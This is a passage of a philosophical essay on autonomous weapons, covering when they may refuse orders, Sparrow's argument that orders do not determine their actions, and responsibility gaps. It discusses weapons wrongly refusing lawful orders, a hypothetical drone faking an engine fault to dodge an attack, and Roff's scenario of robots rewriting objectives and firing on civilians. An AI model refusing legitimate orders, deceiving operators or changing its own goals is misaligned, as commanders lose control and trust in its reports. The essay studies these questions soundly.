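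A bigger difficulty is that the instruction to minimise civilian casualties doesn't set a limit on them. Elsewhere in their report, Lin and colleagues ask whether a position is off limits when the expected civilian deaths exceed the combatant deaths, or when they reach half that number, and whether troops may kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians die too. The law of war weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, so counting the people in the house isn't enough to decide. The robot probably can't judge the military advantage. The officer may be able to, but may not know about the children the robot can detect. If there is time, the robot should hold its fire, report the children and ask whether to proceed. If the officer then repeats the order, the outcome will depend on whether the officer or the robot has final authority.

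Briggs and Scheutz built a small version of this exchange. Their robot r adopts a goal g under the rule

obl(r, g) ∧ ¬per(r, ¬g) ⇒ goal(r, g)

The robot adopts a goal if someone with the right role wants it and the robot is not permitted to leave it undone. The robot has that permission whenever pursuing the goal might harm someone or the robot itself. In the demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot near the edge of a surface to walk forward. Its sonar finds no support ahead, so it declines and gives that reason. The person repeats the order, and it declines again because walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it and orders it forward again, and it walks. Briggs and Scheutz present this as a proof of concept that they had not yet tested systematically.

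The published rules include no way to check whether the promise is true. A weapon with similar rules might refuse to attack the house until an officer told it that the children had left, and then attack. Asking for confirmation works well when an officer is unaware of something, but it offers little protection if the officer lies.

The demonstration also departs from Asimov's Second Law, the best-known rule about robot obedience. That law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, which forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Third Law requires a robot to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that Briggs and Scheutz's robot reverses the Second and Third Laws by ignoring orders that would lead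 it to harm itself. Neither arrangement suits weapons. A loitering munition destroys itself by design, and, as Lin and colleagues observe, a robot that may not injure humans can't attack them. Deleting the First Law would leave the duty to obey without any limit, so something like the laws of war would have to take its place. Whether engineers can write those into software is a separate problem.

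Who makes the final decision is a main theme of *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes letting a person overrule a machine's legal or ethical objection if that person has the authority, understands that the act will violate a norm, and accepts liability for it. But nobody could overrule a refusal that protects other people nearby, because those people can't consent to the risk. The paper's examples are mostly taxis, nurses and household robots, and the scheme works badly for weapons. Nearly every attack endangers people who have not consented, so the protection for bystanders would stop most weapons from firing. If engineers removed that protection, an officer could force an unlawful attack by accepting liability. A weapon would need something closer to the reverse, where an officer could overrule a doubtful judgement about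 risk but not a refusal to commit a manifest crime.

Wrongful refusals matter too. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 10,000 attack orders are unlawful, and a weapon's software refuses 95% of those but also 2% of the lawful ones. On average it would refuse 9.5 unlawful orders and 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 lawful ones, so only about one refusal in 22 would be right. The software might still be worth having if an unlawful attack is more than about 21 times as bad as the loss of a lawful one. But officers who learn that nearly all its refusals are wrong will probably get used to overruling them. Any imperfect detector of rare crimes will have this problem to some degree, which is a good reason to limit refusal to manifestly unlawful orders, roughly as the law on superior orders does for soldiers.

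### The danger of perfect obedience

A weapon that never refused an order would never refuse one wrongly, but it would also carry out atrocities that soldiers might not. Lin and colleagues describe military robots with a "slave morality", which could choose how to pursue their goals but would always have the goal of obeying their commander. They say questions about the robot's ethics then become questions about the commander's. With obedient machines, a commander could carry out a massacre without needing soldiers to cooperate.

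How much protection soldiers provide is uncertain. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops in June 2025. The researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*, reports that only 9% said they would "obey any order". Yet 69% of those asked straight away said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, as did 56% of those who had first thought about the duty to disobey. Depending on the crime, between a third and a half of the troops would be willing to disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop the bomb.

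These are answers to a questionnaire, and people under orders may behave differently. UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* reports that the lab's director, Charli Carpenter, calls whether troops would really disobey a "murkier question". Maurer cites a slightly more encouraging survey of more than 700 paratroopers in the late 1970s, after the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Those most committed to the army were the most likely to favour complying with legal orders, even immoral ones, but not with definitely illegal ones.

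Even a minority of refusers can matter when a crime needs many people. If ten soldiers have to take part, and each independently has a one in three chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. With ten perfectly obedient drones, it is 100%. This calculation overstates how likely soldiers are to stop the crime, because they face the same pressures and are likely to obey together, and a commander can often replace one who refuses. But the criminologist Eva Whitehead studied real cases and found that when some troops disobey, others more easily find the courage to do so.

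Obedience also prevents some crimes. Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear or revenge, sometimes against explicit orders, and Lin and colleagues expect robots to commit fewer because they have no such emotions. Perfectly obedient weapons could well be an improvement under a decent commander, but they would also carry out criminal orders that soldiers might refuse, which is when refusal is most needed. A government that plans atrocities is also the least likely to want weapons that refuse to commit them.

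Building weapons that can refuse orders would only partly replace the soldiers' consciences. Lin and colleagues recall a loophole in Asimov's laws, in which a criminal divides a task so that one robot places the dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it, and none of them has the information to recognise the harm. Soldiers can be tricked in the same way. But a government that controls the software could also delete the rule for refusing orders from every weapon with an update, which it could not do to the scruples of a whole army.

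### The standard, and whether soldiers meet it

A weapon's obedience should therefore be conditional. It should carry out an order from someone entitled to give it, in the sense that person intended and within the weapon's standing constraints, until the order lapses or someone with authority changes it. If the order or the situation is unclear, the weapon should request clarification, and if it can't, it should follow instructions it received beforehand for such cases. It should refuse manifestly unlawful orders.

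The weapon should also refuse openly. Some of the troops in the 2025 survey imagined evading an illegal order by creating a diversion, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". A soldier who does this can be admirable, but a drone that faked an engine fault to avoid an attack would be a disaster even if the attack was wrong, because its operators could no longer tell a refusal from a breakdown and would have reason to doubt its other reports.

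Human soldiers don't fully meet this standard. Many say they would carry out even blatantly criminal orders. From his own experience, Maurer thinks subordinates are least likely to question an order when it concerns a routine task and comes from someone they trust who far outranks them. An unlawful order can have all three features. Soldiers also misunderstand orders, forget them and occasionally ignore them.

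So it would be unreasonable to reject a weapon merely because it sometimes fails to obey. Lin and colleagues similarly want robots to behave more ethically than human soldiers, but do not require them to be perfect. But soldiers have advantages that an average failure rate would miss. A soldier who is unsure can ask a question that nobody anticipated. If one soldier misreads an order, the rest of the unit may not, whereas every copy of a frozen network will make the same error. A fair comparison would also require knowing how often soldiers carry out ordinary, lawful orders as their officers meant them, which surveys about atrocities do not measure.

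## Sparrow's claim that orders do not determine what an autonomous weapon does

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It attacks because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops, not because it mistook the soldiers for something else or received confusing orders. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for such an attack. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend the use of such weapons but still call his argument "the most important argument against killer robots". Part of the argument is about control rather than blame, as Sparrow claims that the officer who sent the aircraft did not control what it did.

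### The argument in steps

Sparrow does not set out the control argument in one place, but it consists of four claims:

1. An autonomous weapon acts on its own internal states, which work like beliefs, desires and values.
2. It can form and revise these states itself, partly by learning from experience.
3. So its decisions may reflect its experience and surroundings as much as its initial programming, or more.
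4. So its orders influence its actions but do not determine them.

The first two claims describe the weapons he expects in the future. The third is about programmers, whom he compares to parents whose children have left their care. The fourth is about the commanding officer. Sparrow writes that the machine's autonomy implies that "its orders do not determine (although they obviously influence) its actions". An officer who uses such a weapon therefore risks being blamed for decisions he or she did not control, and the risk grows as weapons become more autonomous.

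Sparrow says in a footnote that the weapon's reasons need not exist inside it as beliefs and desires. They might be the result of a complex calculation that weighs whatever battlefield factors its programmers specified. An observer would then describe the result in terms of reasons, taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance", as people do when they say that a chess computer wants to protect its queen. On this reading, a trained network could have the internal states the argument needs without having a mind.

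The word "determine" causes more trouble. Strictly, an order determines an action only if the same order always leads to the same action, and no weapon with sensors works like that. A homing missile turns left if its target turns left, and the Phalanx gun fires or holds its fire depending on what its radar detects. If Sparrow meant only this, his claim would be true of weapons that he considers unproblematic. What a commander needs to know is whether the weapon will do one of the things the order allows. If A(x, o) is the set of actions that order o allows in situation x, the commander wants

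f(x, o; θ) to be in A(x, o) for every x the weapon may meet.

An order to attack any tank that crosses a bridge allows many different actions. A weapon could choose among them in ways nobody foresaw and still obey the order perfectly. So Sparrow's claim should worry a commander only if it means the weapon may do something the order does not allow.

### Stray shells and child soldiers

Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons differ from artillery because they can choose their targets, which a shell cannot do. He is answering the objection that commanders already use weapons that don't always do what they intend. Artillery shells sometimes land off target, and an officer who gives the order to fire accepts that risk. Sparrow grants that the comparison might be close enough if autonomy meant only that a weapon's actions are sometimes hard to predict. But he denies that autonomy is either randomness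 or mere unpredictability. A weapon that acted at random would not be acting for reasons. And if autonomy were mere unpredictability, he argues, people should trust weapons less to hit the intended targets the more autonomous they became, whereas they generally think "smart" weapons more reliable than "dumb" ones.

This argument against mere unpredictability is not convincing. A more autonomous weapon could be like a chess program, whose moves are hard to predict but whose results are predictable, and the comparison with artillery would then still hold. Sparrow also seems inconsistent about unpredictability. Early in the paper he says that it alone raises difficult ethical questions, but a few pages later he treats it as not much worse than the scatter of shells.

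There is a better reason to distinguish the two, which is that they go wrong in different patterns. Suppose a gun's shells scatter evenly around the aim point, with a standard deviation of 50 metres in each direction. The chance that a shell lands more than R metres away is then

exp(−R²/(2 × 50²))

which is about 14% for 100 metres and about 1 in 3,000 for 200 metres. A gunner can therefore protect a school by aiming a little further away from it. But distance gives much less protection against a weapon that looks for its own targets. One of Sparrow's examples is LOCAAS, an American munition then under development, which its designers meant to search an area of 33 square miles for targets such as armoured vehicles and missile launchers. If its software mistook school buses for missile launchers, it would fly to a bus anywhere in those 33 square miles. Its commander could still limit the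 danger by making the search area smaller, but would need to know what the software was likely to confuse with what.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make a wide range of decisions, and the people who send them into battle do not control them, although the children are too young to be morally responsible for what they do. When whole armies of children fight, he says, "no one is in control". He stresses that the problem is not that children are especially unreliable. If a commander wants to kill a particular enemy, sending a child assassin might work better than dropping a bomb from a great height. The child will probably kill the right person but might not, and Sparrow thinks this possibility is part of being able to act autonomously.

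Sparrow's comparison with children shows that he does not mean control in the sense of a high success rate. But children have ends of their own, such as finding food, staying safe or going home, before anyone gives them an order. A weapon has only the ends that its design and training have produced, so the comparison assumes that a weapon can have ends that compete with its orders, which the argument needs to establish. Sparrow could reply that the source of a competing end doesn't matter. If training has left a weapon pursuing something other than what its commander wants, the commander has as little control over it as over a child. That seems right, but whether training does this is a technical question, which philosophers can't answer by analysing the concept of autonomy.

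### Existing weapons and the pressure to remove people

Sparrow does not apply his argument to the weapons of 2007. He says that "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. He also accepts that the problem will not arise in the short to medium term if a person has to approve every use of lethal force. The manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme had assured him by email in 2002 that this approval would be required.

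Sparrow doubts that such assurances will last, because the military reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons not to make them wait for approval. Air combat may become too fast for a person to make the decisions. An enemy can jam or destroy the radio link. Once one country has weapons that work without approval, others will have a powerful incentive to follow. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he adds that satellite links limit how many remotely piloted drones a country can fly at once, that submarines have to avoid communicating to stay undetected, and that drone pilots make mistakes because most of their work is extremely boring.

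A possible compromise is a weapon that refers a decision to its operator only when its confidence is low. Sparrow objects that this would slow the weapon down and require a radio link, and that a machine which can't be trusted to judge the ethics of an attack can't be trusted to notice when its judgement is unreliable. The last objection goes too far, because pupils who cannot solve an equation usually know that they can't, and software can flag a picture as unlike anything in its training without identifying what it shows. Such software would still miss cases in which the weapon was confidently wrong, which are probably the most dangerous.

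The prediction about human approval appears accurate so far, judging by Ukraine's account of the Russian V2U drone and by recent American targeting doctrine. But neither shows that orders do not determine what the weapons do, since a country could remove the operator even from a weapon that always obeyed.

Sparrow adds that human approval may provide little control even where it is still required. He describes research on cockpit displays in which a computer analyses radar data and shows the pilot icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but relies almost entirely on the computer's identification of the aircraft. If an icon is wrong, the pilot may destroy a friendly aircraft with a weapon that has followed its orders exactly.

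### Two meanings of autonomy

In moral philosophy, autonomy means acting on ends of one's own, which is much more than the military definition requires. Sparrow uses the philosophical meaning when he says that a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen its ends, and that nobody else can therefore be responsible for its actions. A weapon can find a tank without help and without having chosen its ends, so Sparrow's argument fails if it relies on moving from the military meaning to the philosophical one.

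Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* reports that Heather Roff, a scholar of international affairs, separates the two meanings of autonomy by their Greek roots. One root means giving laws to oneself, which requires a kind of freedom that machines have not so far had. The other, *exousia*, means a power or authority to act, which one person can delegate to another. Roff thinks the second fits weapons better. People then have to ask whether a weapon can do the task and whether they should authorise it to do so. A weapon that attacked the wrong target would have exceeded the authority delegated to it rather than rebelled.

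Lundgren and Wood similarly distinguish "making choices" from "executing processes". They treat it as settled that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a sense that matters to philosophy, ethics or law. Even if they are right, this offers a commander little reassurance, because a machine can execute a process its user didn't want, as a program does when it deletes the wrong files.

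Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, puts the point as a dilemma. If a weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it can respond to moral reasons and bear responsibility, its decisions are its own, and people might wrong it by reprogramming it or sending it to fight for them. If it isn't, responsibility goes back to the people who designed and deployed it, unless the harm was a genuine accident. Robillard thinks software of this kind is morally no different from an office full of people following a collective procedure. He concedes that learning algorithms could conceivably make a weapon's decisions truly its own, but says it would then be a genuine agent and not "some weird moral chimera". In the journal article behind this essay, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon could make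 genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

Sparrow has a good answer, because children make decisions for which they are not fully responsible. He thinks that weapons will occupy a similar region, fuzzy at both ends, between things with little or no autonomy and full moral agents. Robillard might reply that children have limited responsibility to match their limited agency, since he says that responsibility would fall on a weapon in proportion to its autonomy. Dogs are a clearer example. Lundgren and Wood mention that armies have used attack dogs. An attack dog can ignore its handler and bite the wrong person, but no sensible court would put it on trial.

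Control is therefore a separate matter from moral agency. Robillard may be right that blame has to fall either on the machine or on the people behind it, but orders could fail to determine what the weapon does in either case. He accepts that a weapon's output might not match the intentions of the people who contributed to it, but he attributes this to the blind spots found in any large collective project, not to the machine's autonomy. That distinction may not matter to an officer whose weapon has attacked the wrong village.

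Sparrow would do best to drop the idea that weapons choose their ends. His claim requires only that a weapon have internal states that guide what it does and that its orders do not set. The parameters θ of a trained network are such states, and his claim does not depend on whether they amount to beliefs or desires.

### What learning changes

Even if learning makes a weapon depart from its initial programming, the weapon may still follow its orders. It might at first interpret "near the bridge" only crudely, then get closer to what its lieutenant means as the lieutenant corrects its mistakes. It would then have departed from its initial programming by becoming more obedient, much as training makes recruits better at following orders.

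Sparrow could answer that the same weapon might have learned the opposite lesson from different experiences, so its obedience would depend on luck. That is partly true, but how much harm bad luck could do depends on what the learning can change. A drone that learns to fly with a damaged wing pursues the same goal in a new way. If a weapon's classifier learns from bad labels to score civilian lorries as military, the weapon's stated goal is still to attack military vehicles, but it now attacks vehicles that its commander never meant it to attack. Neither weapon has acquired a new goal in the way a soldier might by deciding to desert.

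In *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, Roff (2011) imagines weapons that do acquire new goals. In her scenario, set in 2034, several "rogue" robots rewrite their mission objectives and start firing on civilians and friendly troops. She argues that a commander lacks knowledge and control of such robots because of the way learning machines are programmed. She later told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, that an autonomous plane spontaneously deciding to go to war was "just not going to happen", because people would always decide to use these systems. Both statements could be true, since people could decide to launch robots that later changed their objectives. But a robot can rewrite its objectives only if its designers leave them where its own program can alter them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward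 formula is part of the training program, and learning changes only θ. Even so, experiments suggest that the trained policy sometimes does not pursue what its designers intended.

Fixed goals do not guarantee obedience either. In the footnote about reasons, Sparrow suggests that programmers might give a weapon objectives such as preserving friendly forces, attacking enemy morale and gathering information about new ammunition, and that these could lead it to bomb the surrendering soldiers. Suppose the weapon adds up points for each option. Accepting the surrender earns 40 points for taking 40 enemy soldiers out of the war but loses 15 for the troops who must guard them, which leaves 25. Bombing them also earns 40 points, plus 5 for the effect on enemy morale and minus 2 for the bombs, which makes 43. The weapon therefore bombs them, although it has learned nothing and is pursuing exactly the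 objectives that people gave it. They should have included a rule against attacking anyone who surrenders, and a programmer could have found the omission by reading the program.

So the atrocity Sparrow describes doesn't require learning, and learning may not take control away from the weapon's designers. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a reply to Sparrow, argues that the programmer still controls when and how a weapon learns and can predict its "non-local" behaviour, which presumably means the general pattern of what it does rather than each particular act. A gunner can predict what shells will do about as well, so if the reply is correct, the comparison with artillery is fair after all.

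The reply is plausible for a weapon that stops learning before its final tests, if the tests resemble the war. It is much less plausible for one that learns during a mission. Such a weapon's pattern of behaviour can change with each thing it encounters, whereas the scatter of a gun's shells does not depend on what the first few hit. The programmer chooses the learning rule, but many of the examples the weapon learns from depend on chance and the enemy. Sparrow's point about experience is strong here, though it applies only to the parts of a weapon that engineers allow to keep learning.

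### The comparison with human soldiers

Orders do not determine what soldiers do either, and if that were enough to make an agent unfit for war, no army could use people. Schieman makes a related objection to Sparrow's claim that an autonomous agent's actions stem from its own ends, so nobody else can be responsible for them. By that standard, Schieman argues, no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. Sparrow partly anticipates this, since he admits in another footnote that he has oversimplified and that other people can share responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions.

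Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who slipped away from his checkpoint with three others during his unit's 2005 deployment to Iraq. They raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. His orders were to man the checkpoint, so they did not determine what he did. But his superiors had other ways to control him. The army had waived its normal standards to enlist him despite several criminal convictions, and it kept him on duty after a mental health screening in which he said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Commanders control soldiers partly by deciding whom to send, where to post them and when to take them off duty, and they can make the same decisions about weapons.

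Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also answers Sparrow by looking at the military chain of command, but aims to work out who is responsible.

Sparrow can reply that soldiers, unlike weapons, answer for what they do. In his 2016 article he says it is reasonable to expect soldiers not to target civilians, because they have "both the power and the freedom not to", even if they seldom behave perfectly. This explains why he objects to child soldiers and robots but not to adult troops. But the difference is about whom people can blame, and it does not give a lieutenant more control over a soldier. If anything, the soldier's freedom gives the lieutenant less. The objection to Sparrow therefore succeeds as far as control is concerned, and the mere fact that orders do not determine a weapon's actions can't be what is wrong with the weapon.

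He could have pointed to another difference that does concern control. When no officer is watching, a soldier may still be restrained by conscience, fear of punishment or an understanding of the mission's purpose. These failed to stop Green, but they stop many other soldiers, and commanders rely on them whenever their orders don't cover what happens. An autonomous weapon has only its program and what it learned in training. Whether that is enough depends on the weapon and the mission, since a missile over an empty sea needs much less judgement than a patrol in a town.

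### How likely disobedience is

Sparrow writes that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more it could attack the wrong target. He admits that the precise meaning of "could" here must remain "somewhat mysterious", because explaining it would require a theory of free will. For practical purposes, it would help more to know how often a weapon does this. A weapon that disobeys on one mission in ten could disobey, but so could one that disobeys on one in a million. If an army flew a thousand missions a day, the first would disobey about a hundred times a day and the second about once every three years. A sensible commander would ground the first, and might well trust the second more than most human soldiers.

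The example of the child assassin suggests that these numbers would not change Sparrow's mind. He accepts that a child could be more reliable than a bomb, but he thinks the lack of control matters anyway. In that case, his objection is about who is responsible for a killing when an autonomous weapon disobeys, however rarely that happens, and it no longer depends on disobedience being likely.

Sparrow would have a stronger argument if he said that nobody knows how often such weapons would disobey. A thousand missions in which a weapon obeyed orders are good evidence that it will obey on the next one only if neither the weapon nor its surroundings have changed in a way that matters, and a weapon that learns in the field may have changed between missions. This is a serious reason for caution, and it doesn't depend on a theory of free will. But better evidence could reduce this uncertainty, whereas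 testing would presumably not remove a weapon's capacity to choose its own ends, if it had one.

### Without the strong notion of autonomy

Sparrow has moved towards a more modest position. In his 2016 article, he counts a weapon as autonomous if people can leave it to identify and choose its targets without oversight, and if it is so complex that they cannot be entirely sure what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. His clearest examples are weapons that rely heavily on machine learning, and he means to exclude the Phalanx gun. He suspects that his 2007 argument depends on a "richer and more demanding" idea of autonomy than this. He adds that at least some of the weapons in early development probably have "no agency whatsoever" and arguably just transmit the intentions of the people who command them.

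This is a large concession, because without the richer idea there is no longer a general reason to think that orders cannot determine whether a weapon stays within them. But an order's effect on a trained weapon still depends on parameters that the commander did not set and cannot read. This is true even of a frozen network, although Sparrow connected the problem with learning from experience. Learning in service makes the problem worse, because the effect of an order may change after the last test.

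The weaker claim is only that training may have given an order the wrong effect, and engineers can try to address that by training the weapon better or restricting what it can do. Control then comes in degrees, and a commander might have plenty of it in one mission and very little in another. If weapons really chose their own ends, as the original claim held, making one obedient would mean taking away some of its autonomy, and Sparrow could fairly ask why anyone had built that autonomy in.

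## Who is responsible when the weapon departs from its orders

Sparrow imagined the aircraft that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers so that he could ask who would be to blame. He suggests further motives the aircraft might have, such as testing its weapons or avenging robots that the enemy had destroyed. A pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, but this aircraft has no pilot, and Sparrow concludes that a court could not fairly try anyone for the attack.

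Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a case in which a machine causes a wrong for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The phrase comes from Andreas Matthias, who made the general argument about learning machines in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). In Simpson and Müller's summary, a gap opens when designers build a machine to adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, because nobody can then fully predict what it will do. Matthias's argument depends only on this unpredictability, whereas Sparrow's depends on the machine acting on reasons and ends of its own. Since Sparrow now doubts that all the weapons in development are like that, Matthias's argument is probably more serious for a weapon with a trained policy.

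### Three candidates for blame

Sparrow starts from *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory about how armies may fight. He thinks an army may kill only in ways that somebody can be held morally and legally responsible for. Otherwise, he argues, it treats its enemies "like vermin", and grieving relatives can't learn who was responsible for a death or why it happened. The requirement also has a practical purpose, because courts can't deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, so he condemns a weapon only if its nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills.

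Sparrow then considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. He thinks the programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army accepted that risk by using it. A weapon that learns may also do things the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for the bombing because, he claims, orders do not determine the weapon's actions.

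The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and that punishment has to make them suffer. He imagines docking a robot's wages, locking it up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it, but says these would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If it later turned out to be innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. If one did, he adds, sending it to war would have little point, because armies want robots so that they don't have to risk soldiers' lives, and the robot's life would matter too.

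If none of the three candidates can be held responsible, it is wrong to deploy the weapon. An army could still hold the officer responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would merely replace an injustice to the victims with one to the officer.

The surrendering soldiers are an awkward example for this conclusion, because surrender is one of the most predictable events in war and programmers who made no rule about it would be negligent. There is a responsibility gap only if they included the rule and tested the aircraft properly, and it still learned to break the rule. Sparrow's list of candidates also leaves out the officials who approved the weapon and the politicians who sent it to war, although Simpson and Müller expect blame for a robot's unjust killings to fall usually on senior officers and politicians.

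### Commanders who take a known risk

An obvious reply to Sparrow is that the commander chose to launch the weapon, knowing it might go wrong. Simpson and Müller defend a version of this by returning to child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that operated in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and armed them. Its leader, Joseph Kony, did not control each shot the children fired, but Simpson and Müller have no doubt that he and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings. They compare this with letting a learner driver take a car out alone. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it, and people who do so are responsible for the results.

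Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps do exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Assuming that the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, Simpson and Müller think nobody was fully responsible for his death. An autonomous weapon is different because somebody always launches it, while nobody had armed the boys or given them a task.

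This reply works well for weapons that aren't fit for their task, but not for a weapon that has passed demanding tests and has a better record than human troops. Launching such a weapon is not like handing car keys to a learner. If it then bombs surrendering soldiers, the officer who launched it can answer for that decision, but the decision was reasonable, so there is still nobody to blame for the bombing.

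Strict liability would ensure that somebody answers for a harm, whether or not they were at fault. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, attributes such a proposal to the philosopher Stephen Kershnar. Kershnar also doubts that accountability matters as much as Sparrow thinks. He argues that someone about to die of natural causes may still use force to defend other people, although nobody will be able to hold them to account for a mistake. Cogley replies that the defender could still deserve blame after death, and that strict liability makes someone accountable without showing that they deserve to be.

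Cogley is right about punishment. It would be unjust to imprison an officer for an attack that he or she had taken every reasonable step to prevent. But the law often makes people pay compensation for harm they did not culpably cause, and a state could pay the victims' families without treating the officer as a criminal. Simpson and Müller suggest that a strict legal standard might also reduce unjust deaths by giving armies a reason to be careful. Under a 2026 proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues, someone who overrules a machine's objection accepts liability for the result. The proposal relies partly on consent to make liability fair, but consent does less to justify liability in an army, where a superior may order the officer to accept it.

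Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, denies that responsibility is a fixed quantity in which a subordinate's share reduces the commander's. A commander who gives an order remains responsible for its consequences, and the soldier who carries it out may be responsible too. If so, a weapon's autonomy would not by itself excuse the person who launched it, though that person might be excused if they had no good reason to expect the attack.

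### Failure rates that people can accept

Simpson and Müller's main reply compares weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard, which Simpson and Müller call its *tolerance level*, such as a hundred years of use, temperatures between −20 and 50 °C and vehicles of up to five tons. If a seven-ton lorry brings the bridge down, the driver is to blame. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and probably the inspector as well. But if the bridge met the right standard and collapsed in a flood of a kind expected once in three hundred years, nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

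For some products, one failure doesn't show whether the product met its standard. Suppose regulators accept an anti-malarial drug if it causes hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. When a patient hallucinates, the company is responsible in the sense that it may owe the patient compensation, but it is not blameworthy if the drug is valuable overall and meets the standard. Simpson and Müller think a weapon could similarly be acceptable even if it killed, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants. They call the absence of anyone to blame for such deaths a "blameworthiness gap", and they don't think it makes the weapon wrong to use.

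People who take a drug usually hope to benefit from it, while civilians in a war zone have not agreed to anything. Simpson and Müller answer this difficulty with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death and a government can choose among several policies.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
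|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but to protect everyone else it makes a million people five times as likely to die. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think robots could be like G, because they would remove the danger to the soldiers of the army that uses them and put civilians on the other side in less danger than human troops would. H would be fairer, but it isn't available because an army can't share the safety it gains from robots with the enemy's civilians.

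Simpson and Müller require that civilians face a lower risk of unjust death from a force with robots than from an all-human force, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. They think some robots could meet both conditions, especially where civilians rarely go. Their examples include weapons that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery crossing a border.

These conditions barely cover Sparrow's victims, who are soldiers. Suppose the enemy tries to surrender in 50 of 10,000 engagements. Human troops wrongly attack 5 of the surrendering groups and, in other engagements, 95 groups of civilians. A robot attacks no civilians but bombs all 50 surrendering groups. It halves the number of wrongful attacks and eliminates the risk to civilians, but it raises the risk of attack for those who surrender from one in ten to a certainty. For those soldiers it is policy F. Simpson and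 Müller could easily extend their conditions to protect people who surrender, and they say that others can adapt their account of who is liable to attack. The army would then need to know how often the weapon fails in each kind of situation, because an acceptable average would not be enough.

The comparison between r₁ and r₂ also assumes that human troops would have fought anyway. If a government would risk its robots on an operation but not its soldiers, the risk to civilians without robots would have been zero, and the robots increase it. Simpson and Müller call it a serious objection that robots may make governments too ready to go to war, but treat it as a separate issue. It seems to be part of the same issue, because it affects r₁.

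Cogley raises two other objections. The first is that Simpson and Müller discuss only machines too simple to create Sparrow's gap. This is unfair, since their argument about negligence is meant for more sophisticated machines. The second is more interesting. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it poses less risk to civilians than any before it, and one of its soldiers commits a war crime. The battalion's record does not excuse that soldier, so Cogley argues that a tolerable failure rate can't settle all questions of blame. That is true of soldiers, but it matters for weapons only if a weapon can deserve blame as a soldier can.

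### Conditions settled in advance

Commanders might narrow the gap by deciding in detail what a weapon may do before they launch it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that they sign an *advance control directive*, modelled on the documents in which patients record the medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. She is mainly concerned with systems that act too fast for people to follow, too slowly for people to stay attentive, or in such large numbers that nobody can watch them all. In each case people could think through the decisions beforehand, for example by slowing down a simulated missile defence to examine every decision, or by speeding up a simulated submarine patrol that would otherwise take weeks.

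The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it may operate in, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. The weapon would keep a record for people to examine afterwards. Senior commanders would need to understand, at least in summary, each directive under them, and the most senior would probably accept ultimate responsibility.

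Devitt thinks that responsibility requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act on one's intentions, so a signature alone would not make the commander responsible. An officer who signs after receiving misleading or partial information has not made a free decision, just as a patient has not really consented to an operation if the surgeon concealed its risks. Devitt also warns against turning people into what other writers call a "moral crumple zone", where someone with little influence over a complex system takes the blame when it fails.

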